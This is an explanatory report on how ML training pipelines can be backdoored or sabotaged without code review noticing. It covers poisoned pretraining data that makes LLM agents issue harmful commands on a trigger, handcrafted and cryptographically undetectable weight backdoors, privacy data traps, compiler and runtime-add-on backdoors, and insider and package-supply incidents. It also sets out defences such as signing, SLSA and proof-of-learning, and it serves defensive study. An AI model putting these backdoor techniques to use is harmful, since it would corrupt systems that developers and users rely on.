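These figures favor the attacker, because a request counts as a success if the agent issues the harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts. Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning, because the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one averaged 58.3%. The most effective documents stated the rule in plain prose, written like technical notes. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent had a success rate of 3.2%, compared with 92.7% for the plain prose. A reviewer could therefore approve a filter that removes suspicious conversations but lets the more harmful documents through.

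The figure of 250 documents does not carry over to this behaviour. A share of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, the largest model issued the command for only 1.4% of requests containing the rare characters. The 1.4% comes from a single training run.

Clean training sometimes removes a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes one planted during fine-tuning by poisoning examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Training on clean human preferences then deactivated it. Hu and colleagues trained on preferences from the same collection, but their backdoor was almost unaffected, possibly because the collection deals with harmful requests, so it corrects a backdoor about refusals but teaches the model little about which commands to run.

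Attackers have several ways to get text into training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that public discussion interfaces, where visitors add text to other people's web pages, are another feasible route. It also presents a way to estimate how much of this text remains after developers collect and clean the data. According to Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* (2026), a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator has already put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, after which users could bypass the model's safeguards.

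### Starting weights that someone has edited

In the bank's code, inherited weights appear only as a file name. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker can add a backdoor to such a file without training anything. They found units that contributed little to an image model's normal answers, then changed the surrounding weights so that these units connected the trigger to the attacker's chosen answer. This took a few minutes for simple models and an hour for a complex one, and needed at most 250 example images.

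The edited models gave the chosen answer for at least 96% of images with the trigger, while their accuracy on other images fell by at most about three percentage points. A statistical check of the weights did not reveal the changes. Fine-tuning on clean images reduced the success rate by only about 11%.

Hong and colleagues compare a model file to a compiled program, in which nobody expects an automatic tool to find every hidden function. They believe no defence can stop all such backdoors. This is an informed opinion rather than a proven result, because their experiments used small image models and defences from 2021 or earlier.

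Edited weights can also steal data. In federated learning, as described earlier, a server can recover a training example by dividing one slope in a model update by another. A supplier of pretrained weights has a harder task, because the supplier sees only the finished model, after thousands of updates have accumulated. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, overcame this with "data traps", units that record one example and then switch themselves off. A trap works in three steps:

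1. The unit computes *h* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* and passes the result on only if it is positive. The supplier sets the weights so that very few examples make it positive.
2. When an example does, the optimiser subtracts η × *g* × *x*₁ from *w*₁, η × *g* × *x*₂ from *w*₂, and η × *g* from *b*. Here η is the learning rate and *g* is the slope of the loss with respect to *h*.
3. The supplier has arranged the later layers to make *g* very large, so this one update pushes *h* below zero for all future examples. The unit then outputs zero, and the optimiser no longer changes its weights.

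Suppose the bank scales its data between 0 and 1, and a payment with an amount of 0.25 and an hour of 0.125 opens the trap. If η × *g* is 10, the two weights fall by 2.5 and 1.25, and *b* falls by 10. After training, the supplier compares the final values with the original ones and divides each weight's change by the change in *b*, which gives the payment's scaled amount and hour, 0.25 and 0.125.

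The trap closes only if *g* is positive. For a model that chooses among 1,000 classes, this happens about 99.9% of the time, but for a detector with two classes it would happen about half the time. A trap that stays open records a useless mixture of examples, and in larger models it can ruin training.

Feng and Tramèr recovered recognisable greyscale images from a fine-tuned image model and nearly perfect questions from a fine-tuned language model. The traps reduced both models' accuracy, and the published results come from runs in which training did not break down. The experiments covered only fine-tuning that updates all the weights, not methods that save compute by training a small number of added weights. Small changes to the architecture would have made the traps easier to build, but the researchers avoided them because such changes might have made the attack too obvious. Reviewing the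 architecture therefore makes such an attack harder, even though it does not reveal edited weights.

Tampered weights can also make differentially private training leak more than developers expect. Some developers accept a large privacy limit ε, such as 8 or 9, because audits of the finished model usually find leakage well below it. Feng and Tramèr used starting weights that concentrated one example's influence in one place, and they measured leakage close to the limit just by querying the finished model. The mathematical guarantee still held, but with ε that large it was too weak to protect the data from a hostile supplier.

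*Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler attack of the same name. The altered weights make a fine-tuned model reveal much more about whether a particular example was in its training data. The attacker only needs to query the model, and the method worked on large language models and on models that combine images and text.

### The order of the data

Training on the same data in a different order can also produce different weights. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, a learning rate of 0.5 and two training examples. The slope of the loss is *w* − 1 for example A and *w* + 1 for example B. The later example has more influence here. If A comes first, the weight goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to −0.25. If B comes first, it goes from 0 to −0.5 and then to 0.25.

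With a realistic learning rate, the effect of each pair is tiny, and random shuffling tends to even it out. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) chose the order deliberately. They trained a small model alongside the target, used it to estimate how difficult each example was, and arranged the data by difficulty. They tried four arrangements, and the table gives the lowest accuracy from their main comparison, which used batches of 32 examples. Some other settings lowered accuracy further.

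| Task | Random order | Same batches in a different order | Examples regrouped into different batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise 10 kinds of object | 90.5% | 78.2% | 26.1% |
| Recognise 100 kinds of object | 75.6% | 51.5% | 18.0% |
| Sort news articles by topic | 90.9% | 90.4% | 56.5% |

The bank would notice most of these losses when it tested the detector, but a backdoor is harder to notice. Shumailov and colleagues worked out how images with a trigger would change the weights, then searched the genuine images for batches that would change them in nearly the same way. The model learned to respond to the trigger even though none of its training images contained it.

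When the attacker could see the model, a flag-like pattern across the whole image produced the attacker's chosen answer 91% of the time, compared with over 99% for ordinary data poisoning. Accuracy on normal images was 78.5%, against 79.6% for a model trained in random order. When the attacker had to rely on a substitute model, the success rate ranged from 49% to 68%, depending on the batch size. A trigger made of white lines worked at most 34% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing.

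This attack needs software that monitors training and selects each batch. A reviewer might find this software in the bank's data-loading code, but it could equally be in the operating system or the storage service. The version of the attack that plants a backdoor can repeat some examples and leave out others, so a log of the examples in each batch might expose it.

### Why a chosen seed looks like any other

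An insider can influence the order of the data and the starting weights without extra software by choosing the seed. Suppose he trains the fraud detector with 1,000 seeds and keeps the one that produces the model least likely to flag a friend's shop. The configuration then contains an ordinary number, such as 48213, and the reviewer can't tell from it whether the insider picked it at random or after 1,000 trials.

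This method is limited because the insider needs about 1,000 runs to get a result that occurs by chance once in 1,000. He might get a small bias this way, but he is very unlikely to get a complete backdoor. The bank can prevent this by having someone else choose the seed after the reviewer has approved the code. Shumailov and colleagues ask more generally that developers be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from.

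Seeds for privacy noise also have to be secret, because anyone who knows the seed can calculate the noise. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) studied how popular machine-learning frameworks handle randomness and found no common policy. Some set the seed from a fixed piece of text or the system clock, and some use generators for private training that do not meet cryptographic standards. The paper's tool, RNGGuard, uses static analysis to find the random functions in a library and replaces insecure ones while the program runs. The replacement slows programs moderately, and testing the quality of the random numbers at the same time slows them much more.

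Such tests can miss a careful attacker. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes an attack on randomised smoothing, a method that adds random noise to a model's inputs to certify that small changes to those inputs will not alter its answers. The attack produces false certificates by flipping selected bits in the random numbers. NIST's standard randomness tests, at their default settings, are very unlikely to detect it.

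### A backdoor made of random numbers

An attacker who can choose the random numbers themselves has much more freedom than one who can choose only a seed. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for some models, such an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical test can find. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by changing the application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

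The proofs use two definitions of undetectability. A backdoor has *black-box undetectability* if testers who can only submit inputs and read the answers cannot tell the backdoored model from a clean one. It has *white-box undetectability* if testers still cannot tell them apart when given the full architecture, all the weights and the training data. Both definitions consider only efficient tests, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This excludes trying every possible key, which might succeed but would take far too long.

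Goldwasser and colleagues achieve black-box undetectability by adding a signature check to the model. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If part of an input is a valid signature for the rest, the check sets the model's answer. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. This works for any classifier, and the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, the check is an extra part of the model, and the proof does not guarantee that it stays hidden from someone who reads the architecture or the weights.

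The white-box construction adds nothing to the model. It uses a method called random Fourier features, in which the model computes

answer = sign of [*w*₁ cos 2π(*g*₁·*x* + *b*₁) + *w*₂ cos 2π(*g*₂·*x* + *b*₂) + …]

Here *x* is the application, written as a list of numbers, and *g*₁·*x* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The agreed training code draws every *g* and *b* at random, keeps them fixed, and trains only the *w* values.

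A dishonest company runs the same code on the same data but draws the random numbers from a different distribution. It picks a secret list of numbers *k* and makes sure that, for every *g*, the product *g*·*k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an application then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. If *g*₁·*x* + *b*₁ is 0.10 turns, the cosine is 0.81. If *g*₁·*k* is 3.5, adding *k* changes the angle to 3.60 turns and the cosine to −0.81. All the terms change sign, so their sum does too, and a rejection becomes an approval.

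The numbers look like ordinary random ones to anyone who does not know *k*. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an efficient program that could tell the difference would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are too hard even for quantum computers, and base new encryption methods on them.

The model could therefore have a backdoor even if a reviewer approved every line of the code, an auditor checked every record, and the company proved that it had run that code on those records. The bank would also need assurance about the random numbers. It could supply them itself, or several parties could generate them together, which is safe as long as at least one is honest. These remedies suit a company that only provides computing power. A company that also designs the model would still have other ways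 to cheat.

### Which models the proof covers

The white-box proof covers two types of model, each with a single layer between input and output. One uses cosines, as above. The other uses ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Its proof assumes that a faint pattern is hard to find in a large amount of random data. In both types, the middle layer keeps its random values and training adjusts only the output layer. Most modern networks have many layers, all of which are trained. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor would survive that training.

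The theorem shows that undetectable backdoors exist for these models, but not that every backdoor is undetectable, or that a particular backdoor in a language model is. The researchers expect that backdoors planted by poisoning the data would usually leave traces that statistical methods can find. Even the cosine backdoor stays secret only until someone sees it used, because the company adds the same *k* to every application. Anyone who obtains the original and changed versions of an application can learn the key by subtracting one from the other.

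*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that the cosine backdoor may not give its owner any special power. Many models have adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a wrong answer, and finding them does not require a key. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, someone without the key can efficiently find changes that work better than the backdoor. The 2022 paper compared its backdoor only with adversarial examples that occur naturally, which need larger changes.

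Their own construction applies to deep networks whose first layer compresses the input with fixed random weights, whose inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, and whose remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Every such network, honest or not, has some pairs of very different inputs with almost identical outputs, but finding such a pair is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. A dishonest trainer first chooses a difference between two inputs, then generates the first layer so that changing an input by that difference barely affects the output. The trainer can then make the network treat any input almost the same as a very different one.

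Even with unlimited computing power, a tester could do little better than guess whether the network had been altered. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers to *m*, any test's advantage over guessing is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring some smaller factors. For 10,000 numbers compressed to 100, that limit is about 0.1. Stronger compression reduces the tester's advantage and makes the backdoor more powerful.

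| Construction | Models covered | What the trainer changes | Who cannot detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (2022) | Any classifier | Adds a part to the model | Efficient testers who can only query the model |
| Random features (2022) | One middle layer with fixed random weights | The random numbers | Efficient testers who have the weights and data |
| Compressing first layer (2026) | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | The random numbers for the first layer | Any tester, apart from a small advantage over guessing |

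Other researchers have studied models closer to the ones people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the 2022 method for ReLU networks to pretrained image classifiers with many layers, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also deals with modern networks. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues proposed in 2024 hiding a backdoor with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that scrambles a program while preserving what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this technique is far too slow to be practical, and that the proof requires the honest models to contain scrambled programs too, which real models do not.

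### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If the bank cannot find out whether a model has a backdoor, it might still be able to disable one, most obviously by training the model a little further on clean data. But the 2022 paper also proves that a trainer can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that this training does not change it. The rewritten network would keep its signature check, though a customer might well become suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect.

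Another method is to make several copies of each input, add different random noise to each copy, and average the model's answers. This disrupts a backdoor that depends on a very small change to the input, as long as the noise is larger than the change. An attacker who knows how much noise the bank adds can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. Adding enough noise to stop that backdoor too may make the model useless for ordinary applications.

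Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) note in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that averaging a model's answers over similar inputs can also fail, because an attacker can corrupt the answers for the whole neighbourhood. They propose querying the model at random points far from the suspicious input and calculating the answer from the results. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

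Suppose the correct risk score for a payment is 0.002 times the amount, and the model has a backdoor that activates when the amount is 4,137.29 euros. The bank splits this amount at random, for example into 1,500 and 2,637.29, and has the model score each part. The scores are 3.00 and 5.27, which add up to 8.27, the correct score for the whole payment. The model never receives the amount that activates the backdoor. If the model is wrong about one of the parts, the bank can repeat this with other random splits and combine the results.

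The calculation works because the correct score is proportional to the amount, but real fraud does not follow such a simple rule. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that versions of the method work when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of yes-or-no rules that includes small decision trees. They also prove that no method can work without some assumption about the correct answers. They assume nothing about the model, so their results hold however maliciously it was trained.

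The method guarantees that the bank will get essentially the same answer whether or not the model has a backdoor. The answers are accurate on average, but any single one may be wrong. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues studied a related problem, in which the attacker chooses the task and the input is random, and found that defence is possible in some cases but not others. Goldwasser and colleagues regard their proofs as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day protect real models.

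## Is the reviewed code the code that trained the model?

The bank keeps its training code in a Git repository, which records every change and gives each version an identifier calculated from the contents of its files. If the training job starts from the version the reviewer approved, the bank's own files are the ones he read. But those files are a small part of what runs. The line `import torch` makes Python load whatever copy of PyTorch it finds on the machine, and that copy is not in the bank's repository. PyTorch also relies on other packages, compilers and a runtime, the software that carries out a model's operations. Someone can alter any of this software without changing the approved code.

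### An intern at ByteDance

In August 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of AI models. It confirmed this in October, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that ByteDance said claims that the incident had involved 8,000 graphics chips and cost tens of millions of dollars were "seriously exaggerated". The company also denied any effect on its online business, commercial projects or large models.

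In a notice of 5 November, ByteDance accused the intern of writing and altering code in June and July 2024 to attack his team's research because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources, according to *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Mo and Goh of Reuters identified him as Tian Keyu. Xu's *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* (2024) reports that ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), expenses and a public apology, and that a Beijing court accepted the case on 25 November.

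Wu, of the news site TechNode, relays a rumour reported in the Chinese press that the intern had used a flaw in Hugging Face to insert destructive code into shared models. ByteDance's published statements did not mention such a flaw.

Tian gave his account on a podcast in October 2026. 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, quotes him denying that he poisoned a model. He said he had stopped another intern's programs because that intern kept stopping other people's. Former colleagues then circulated a much more serious account, with three named witnesses. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) compares the two versions.

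| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasted | June and July 2024 | About ten days | Four months |
| What he did | Wrote and altered code to attack training | Stopped programs by hand about five times, using code that GPT wrote for him | Altered installed PyTorch code and kept scripts for disrupting training |
| What it affected | His team's research | One intern's experiments | Two research projects, one of them a large video model called Goku |

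In its first ruling, the court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the claim for 8 million and the demand for an apology. Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that he also had to forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian describes the 500,000 yuan as equal to his wages plus some legal costs, so it is unclear whether the forfeited wages are in addition to that sum. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

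For code review, the allegation about PyTorch matters most, and ByteDance has not publicly confirmed it. The former colleagues say that on 30 July 2024, while investigating a fault, they noticed by chance that `DataLoader`, PyTorch's data-loading code, had been changed on one machine. The altered copy was in a Docker container, a bundle of libraries and settings in which a program runs. According to their document, login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. They write that the next day the team found scripts in Tian's folder that interfered with gradients and with how machines divide up the data. 凤凰网 confirmed parts of the witnesses' backgrounds, but neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new claims.

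An anonymous web page, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, makes a similar accusation. It lists changes to random seeds, data loading and the direction of the optimiser's steps, all inside containers that Git did not track.

If these accounts are right, the team's research code could have passed any review. The line `from torch.utils.data import DataLoader` looks the same whether or not someone has altered the file it loads, so rereading the repository after training went wrong would not have helped.

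Altered code may be hard to detect from the training run itself. Suppose 100 machines each calculate a gradient, the gradients are normally similar, and the program averages them. If one machine reverses the sign of its gradient, the average shrinks to (99 − 1) ÷ 100, or 98% of its proper size. Training slows slightly, which could have many innocent causes. If the altered code runs only occasionally, repeating the job may not reproduce the fault.

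The former colleagues say Goku's engineers had this kind of difficulty from May to July 2024, when they repeatedly checked logs, reran jobs and moved them between machines. When a run recovered after a change, the engineers could not tell whether they had fixed the cause. The former colleagues also allege that Tian attended the meetings about the faults, so he would have known where the engineers were looking.

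### Getting past the review

A person with access to the machines may not need to change any code to disrupt training. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that a Beijing engineer logged in to a group of servers in September 2024 with an account that should no longer have worked. He deleted 89 terabytes of another department's files, including training data and models, with a command that ran for 17 hours before anyone stopped it. The loss halted the company's model training. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison.

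On 14 May 2025, someone made an unauthorised edit to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before it answers, and the edit told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. That month, xAI publicly acknowledged that the edit had circumvented its existing code review process for prompt changes, but did not explain how. It promised additional checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

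This incident changed a deployed product's prompt but not the model's weights, so xAI could undo the edit by restoring the old prompt. If someone had bypassed review to change a loss function, correcting the code afterwards would not have repaired a model that had already trained on it. RAND's ban on "force submit" functions is meant to prevent such bypasses.

### Packages that differ from their source

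Python programmers usually install packages with pip, which downloads them from PyPI, a public collection that anyone can upload to. The reviewer at the bank sees a package's name and perhaps a version number. In December 2022, some PyTorch users got the wrong package even though the name was correct.

PyTorch releases an experimental version every night. This version once depended on a package called `torchtriton`, which the PyTorch team kept on its own server. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, so an attacker could upload a malicious package there under the same name. When the name existed in both places, pip installed the PyPI version.

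According to PyTorch's notice, the attack affected people who used pip to install the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022. The stable releases were safe. The malicious package sent the attacker files from the user's home directory and environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys. It did this only if a program loaded the package explicitly, which PyTorch did not do by default.

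The malicious code never appeared in PyTorch's repository. The list of dependencies there contained the name the developers had intended, so a reviewer would have had no reason to object to it. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes the incident as the addition of a malicious dependency to PyTorch, which could suggest that someone had changed PyTorch's code.

The compromise of LiteLLM, a library that lets programs use many companies' language models through one interface, also bypassed the repository. A training pipeline might use LiteLLM to have a language model grade answers or write examples. *(A)iSpy* dates the compromise to 2024, but LiteLLM's notice gives the date as 24 March 2026. That day, attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. Both stole credentials, and 1.82.8 also included a file that Python runs whenever it starts,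 so the theft could happen even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

Reviewing LiteLLM's code on GitHub would not have revealed the harmful code, because the attackers had added it only to the published packages. LiteLLM suspected that they had got in through Trivy, a security scanner that ran in LiteLLM's automated build and had been attacked earlier.

*(A)iSpy* mentions another case, in which part of the harmful code was in the repository. XZ Utils is a set of compression programs found on most Linux systems. In 2024 a developer discovered that one of its maintainers, who had spent about two years earning the project's trust, had planted a backdoor. The maintainer had hidden most of it in the repository as compressed test files, which people cannot read as code. The instructions that unpacked and activated those files were only in the version released for download.

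If the bank's configuration file lists `litellm` without a version number, pip normally installs the newest version available. Two jobs launched a day apart could then run different code, even though both used the same approved version of the bank's own code. Specifying an exact version prevents this, but it protects the bank only if that version was clean when the bank chose it.

### Thompson's compiler

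A careful team could download the source code of every package, read it, and build the packages itself. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in 1984 why even this might not be enough. His lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* describes a backdoor that does not appear in any source code:

1. Thompson alters the source code of a compiler so that it recognises the Unix login program. Whenever it compiles that program, it adds code that accepts a secret password.
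2. He adds another alteration, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code. Whenever it compiles a new copy of itself, it adds both alterations to the copy.
3. He compiles this source once and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. He removes both alterations from the source code.

A reviewer can now read the source code of the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong with either. But building a new compiler requires an existing one, and the installed compiler reinserts the alterations each time. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who build it with tools they cannot trust.

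The attack keeps working only if the altered compiler still recognises both programs after their developers rewrite them. David A. Wheeler, a software security researcher, later showed that people can test for the attack by building the compiler's source with a different compiler, using the result to build the source again, and comparing that final build with what the suspect compiler produces from the same source. If the builds are repeatable and the other compiler does not contain the same backdoor, any difference needs explaining.

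### A backdoor added during compilation

Clifford and colleagues applied Thompson's argument to machine learning. They modified TVM, a widely used compiler for neural networks, to add a backdoor when it compiles a clean model after training. The data, training code, architecture and weights are all clean, and if the bank retrains the model and uses the same compiler, the new compiled model will have a backdoor too.

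The compiler adds a trigger detector and a path to the output, as in an architectural backdoor. The trigger is a pattern of repetition. The attacker chooses a list of ones and zeros, for example 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, and the detector searches for a stretch of text in which the same word appears at every 1 and at none of the 0s. The phrase "and the dog and cat and" would match. Any other word, or an invisible character, could replace "and". For images, the pattern consists of minimal colour differences in a 10-by-10-pixel patch.

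In the experiments, the backdoor worked every time and never changed the answer to an input without the trigger. Testers are very unlikely to find the trigger by accident. The text version has seven gaps between repeated words, each up to nine words long, which gives 9⁷ or about 4.8 million possible patterns. The researchers searched Wikipedia for the pattern they used and found no match. But a tester who knew the scheme could try them all in about 80 minutes at 1,000 patterns a second, and Clifford and colleagues accept that this version deters only a casual defender. The image trigger has 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, far more than anyone could try.

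Whether an inspector could notice the backdoor depends on where in the pipeline they look.

| What someone inspects | Whether the backdoor shows |
|---|---|
| Training data, training code, weights | No, because the backdoor does not exist yet |
| Source code of the compiler | Yes, if it is available, matches the installed compiler, and a person reads it line by line |
| Computation graph after the compiler has altered it | Yes, as extra operations between input and output, if the compiler keeps a readable copy |
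| Compiled model | Only if the inspector knows what to look for |
| Answers of the running model | Almost never |

TVM can save the computation graph in a readable file or compile the whole model into machine instructions. The researchers chose the second method because it makes the original graph much harder to reconstruct. They examined a compiled language model with a decompiler, which converts machine instructions back into something like source code. The model came to several tens of thousands of lines, and the backdoor added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000. Three of the added functions had revealing names, but someone who distributes an already compiled model could remove the names.

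Reading the compiler's source helps only if the attacker has put the change there, for instance by contributing support for a new chip. It does not help a company that installs a ready-made compiler or downloads a compiled model. Clifford and colleagues say static analysis would not help either, because the added code contains no programming error. A person has to recognise that the code does something the user does not want.

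Adding random noise to the input disrupts some other backdoors and also destroys this trigger. The bank could run each input with and without noise and treat two completely different answers as a sign of a backdoor, but this doubles the computation, and an attacker can again design the backdoor to withstand the noise. A signature on the compiled model would show who produced it, but that supplier might have unknowingly used a compromised compiler.

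### When the compiler is honest

Even a compiler that nobody has tampered with can change a model's behaviour. Compilers rearrange a model's arithmetic to make it run faster, and as with batch size, adding numbers in a different order can change the rounded result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model that treats numbers above 0.6 differently would treat these two results differently.

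In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) exploited such differences to prepare models in which a trigger had no effect before compilation but worked every time afterwards. They tested six models with official, unmodified versions of three compilers. The models behaved normally on other inputs, and backdoor detectors did not flag them.

In this attack the harmful part is in the weights, so someone who controls only the model can carry it out. Neither reviewing the compiler's code nor testing the model before compilation would reveal the attack. The researchers also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face and found inputs that had a similar effect in 31 of them, although nobody had planted anything. As with the fast matrix routine that let one user's text influence another's answer, the compiled model can behave differently from the one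 the code describes. The bank therefore needs to test the version it will use.

### Add-ons that watch training

ImpNet alters a model after training, but a malicious runtime can interfere during training. *(A)iSpy* describes a malicious add-on for ONNX Runtime, which can train models as well as run them. Runtimes accept add-ons because every AI chipmaker needs to supply its own code, which needs direct access to the numbers in memory to be fast. A developer might install the malicious add-on hoping to speed up training.

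In ONNX Runtime, the add-on can read and change the gradients after the program calculates them and before the optimiser uses them, while the training script stays exactly as the reviewer approved it. The attack on integrity also needs an accomplice to place a poisoned example with a faint hidden mark in the training data. When the add-on detects the mark, it enlarges that example's gradient and feeds it back into later batches. A single poisoned image had almost no effect on its own, but with the add-on it was enough to plant a backdoor that worked more than 97% of the time on three standard image collections.

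Each half of the attack looks minor to anyone inspecting it. Someone checking the data would have to find one image in a large collection, and someone checking the software would see an add-on that multiplies and compares numbers, as legitimate add-ons do. Five malware scanners missed it because their public rules do not cover this kind of program. The add-on also doesn't open network connections or start other programs, which monitoring software might notice. It can steal a developer's training settings by teaching the model to answer certain reading questions with code words. The accomplice then gets the settings by asking the finished model those questions.

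The attack requires someone to install the add-on, and how much the add-on can access depends on the software it plugs into. PyTorch gives outside code less access than ONNX Runtime does, because the code can reach the gradients only through hooks, which are functions that PyTorch calls at set points during training. In NVIDIA's TensorRT, which runs finished models, an add-on can read only the inputs to its own operation. A reviewer at the bank can't see what an add-on will do during training, but can see its name in the package list and ask why the job needs it.

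## Which checks cover what code review misses?

A reviewer can ask why a job needs a certain package, but the answer helps little if the machines run something else. Privacy audits, proofs that a model keeps users' data separate, and tests of what a reward function receives each cover one kind of fault. More general checks include controlling which code the company's machines run, repeating parts of the training, monitoring a run for broken rules, and examining the finished model.

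### Launching only approved code

The engineer at the bank can bypass code review if she can start a training job from her own copy of the code. To prevent this, the launch system can require the identifier of a version in the shared repository. It then looks up who approved that version, blocks the job if the approval is missing, and otherwise fetches the code directly from the repository. Google has described a similar system, Binary Authorization for Borg, which checks software before it runs in the company's data centres.

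Such systems depend on hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different string. At the bank, the chain from code to weights might look like this, with each hash shortened to four characters:

1. The reviewer approves version `9f3c` of the training code. The repository stores a signed record with this hash and the names of the author and the reviewer.
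2. A build service fetches `9f3c`, installs the packages it needs, and puts everything into a container with the hash `41d0`. It signs a record that links `41d0` to `9f3c` and lists the hash of every package.
3. The engineer asks to launch `41d0`. The launch system follows the record back to `9f3c`, finds the approval, recalculates the container's hash and starts the job.
4. When training ends, the training service calculates the hash of the weights file, `c27e`. It signs a record that links `c27e` to `41d0`, the configuration, the seed, and the hashes of the data and the starting weights.
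5. Before deployment, another program recalculates the hash of the weights. If it is still `c27e` and the records lead back to an approved version, the detector goes live.

If someone had altered `DataLoader` in the stored container, the recalculated hash in step 3 would no longer be `41d0`. The check would not stop someone who logs in to the machine and changes the file after the job starts.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), sets rules for recording how software is built. These rules have three levels. Level 1 requires a package to come with a build record. Level 2 requires a hosted service to produce and sign the record, so the developers cannot simply write it themselves. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and to keep its signing key out of reach of the code being built.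 OpenSSF added rules for source code in 2025, and the strictest level requires two people to agree to each change.

OpenSSF wrote SLSA for software packages, but the bank could treat a training job as a build and the weights as its output. A package's SLSA level does not depend on the levels of its dependencies, so a container could meet the strictest build rules and still include the malicious `torchtriton`.

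The malicious LiteLLM versions had no record showing that they were built from the project's repository. A bank that required such a record would have rejected them, if the genuine versions normally had one. But the XZ maintainer was entitled to publish releases, so a signature on the backdoored version would have been valid.

OpenSSF also publishes a tool for signing models, which reached version 1.0 in April 2025. It hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes and signs the list. As OWASP explains, signing the weights alone is not enough, because changes to the model's configuration files, the code that runs it or the vocabulary that divides text into tokens can also alter its behaviour.

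A valid signature shows that the files came from the holder of a certain key and have not changed since they were signed, but not that the model behaves well. If the training data included the fraudster's purchases of exactly 4,137.29 euros, the detector could have learned to treat that amount as safe, and every hash in the bank's chain would still match.

Hashing and signing a finished model take very little compute compared with training it. A bigger drawback is that researchers can no longer try out unfinished code wherever they like. The bank might let them run unapproved jobs on separate machines that have no customer data, and never deploy the resulting weights.

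The link between `41d0` and `c27e` is the hardest to verify. Anyone with the weights file can recalculate its hash, but working out from the code and data what the hash should be requires repeating the training. Until someone does that, anyone relying on the record has to trust the service that signed it.

### Repeating short stretches of training

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed keeping enough records for an outsider to repeat any part of a training run. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, say every 100 steps, along with the settings, hashes of the data and a list of the examples in each batch. A verifier loads one checkpoint, trains for 100 steps on the listed batches, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the original machines used an altered optimiser and the verifier uses a clean one, the two results should differ.

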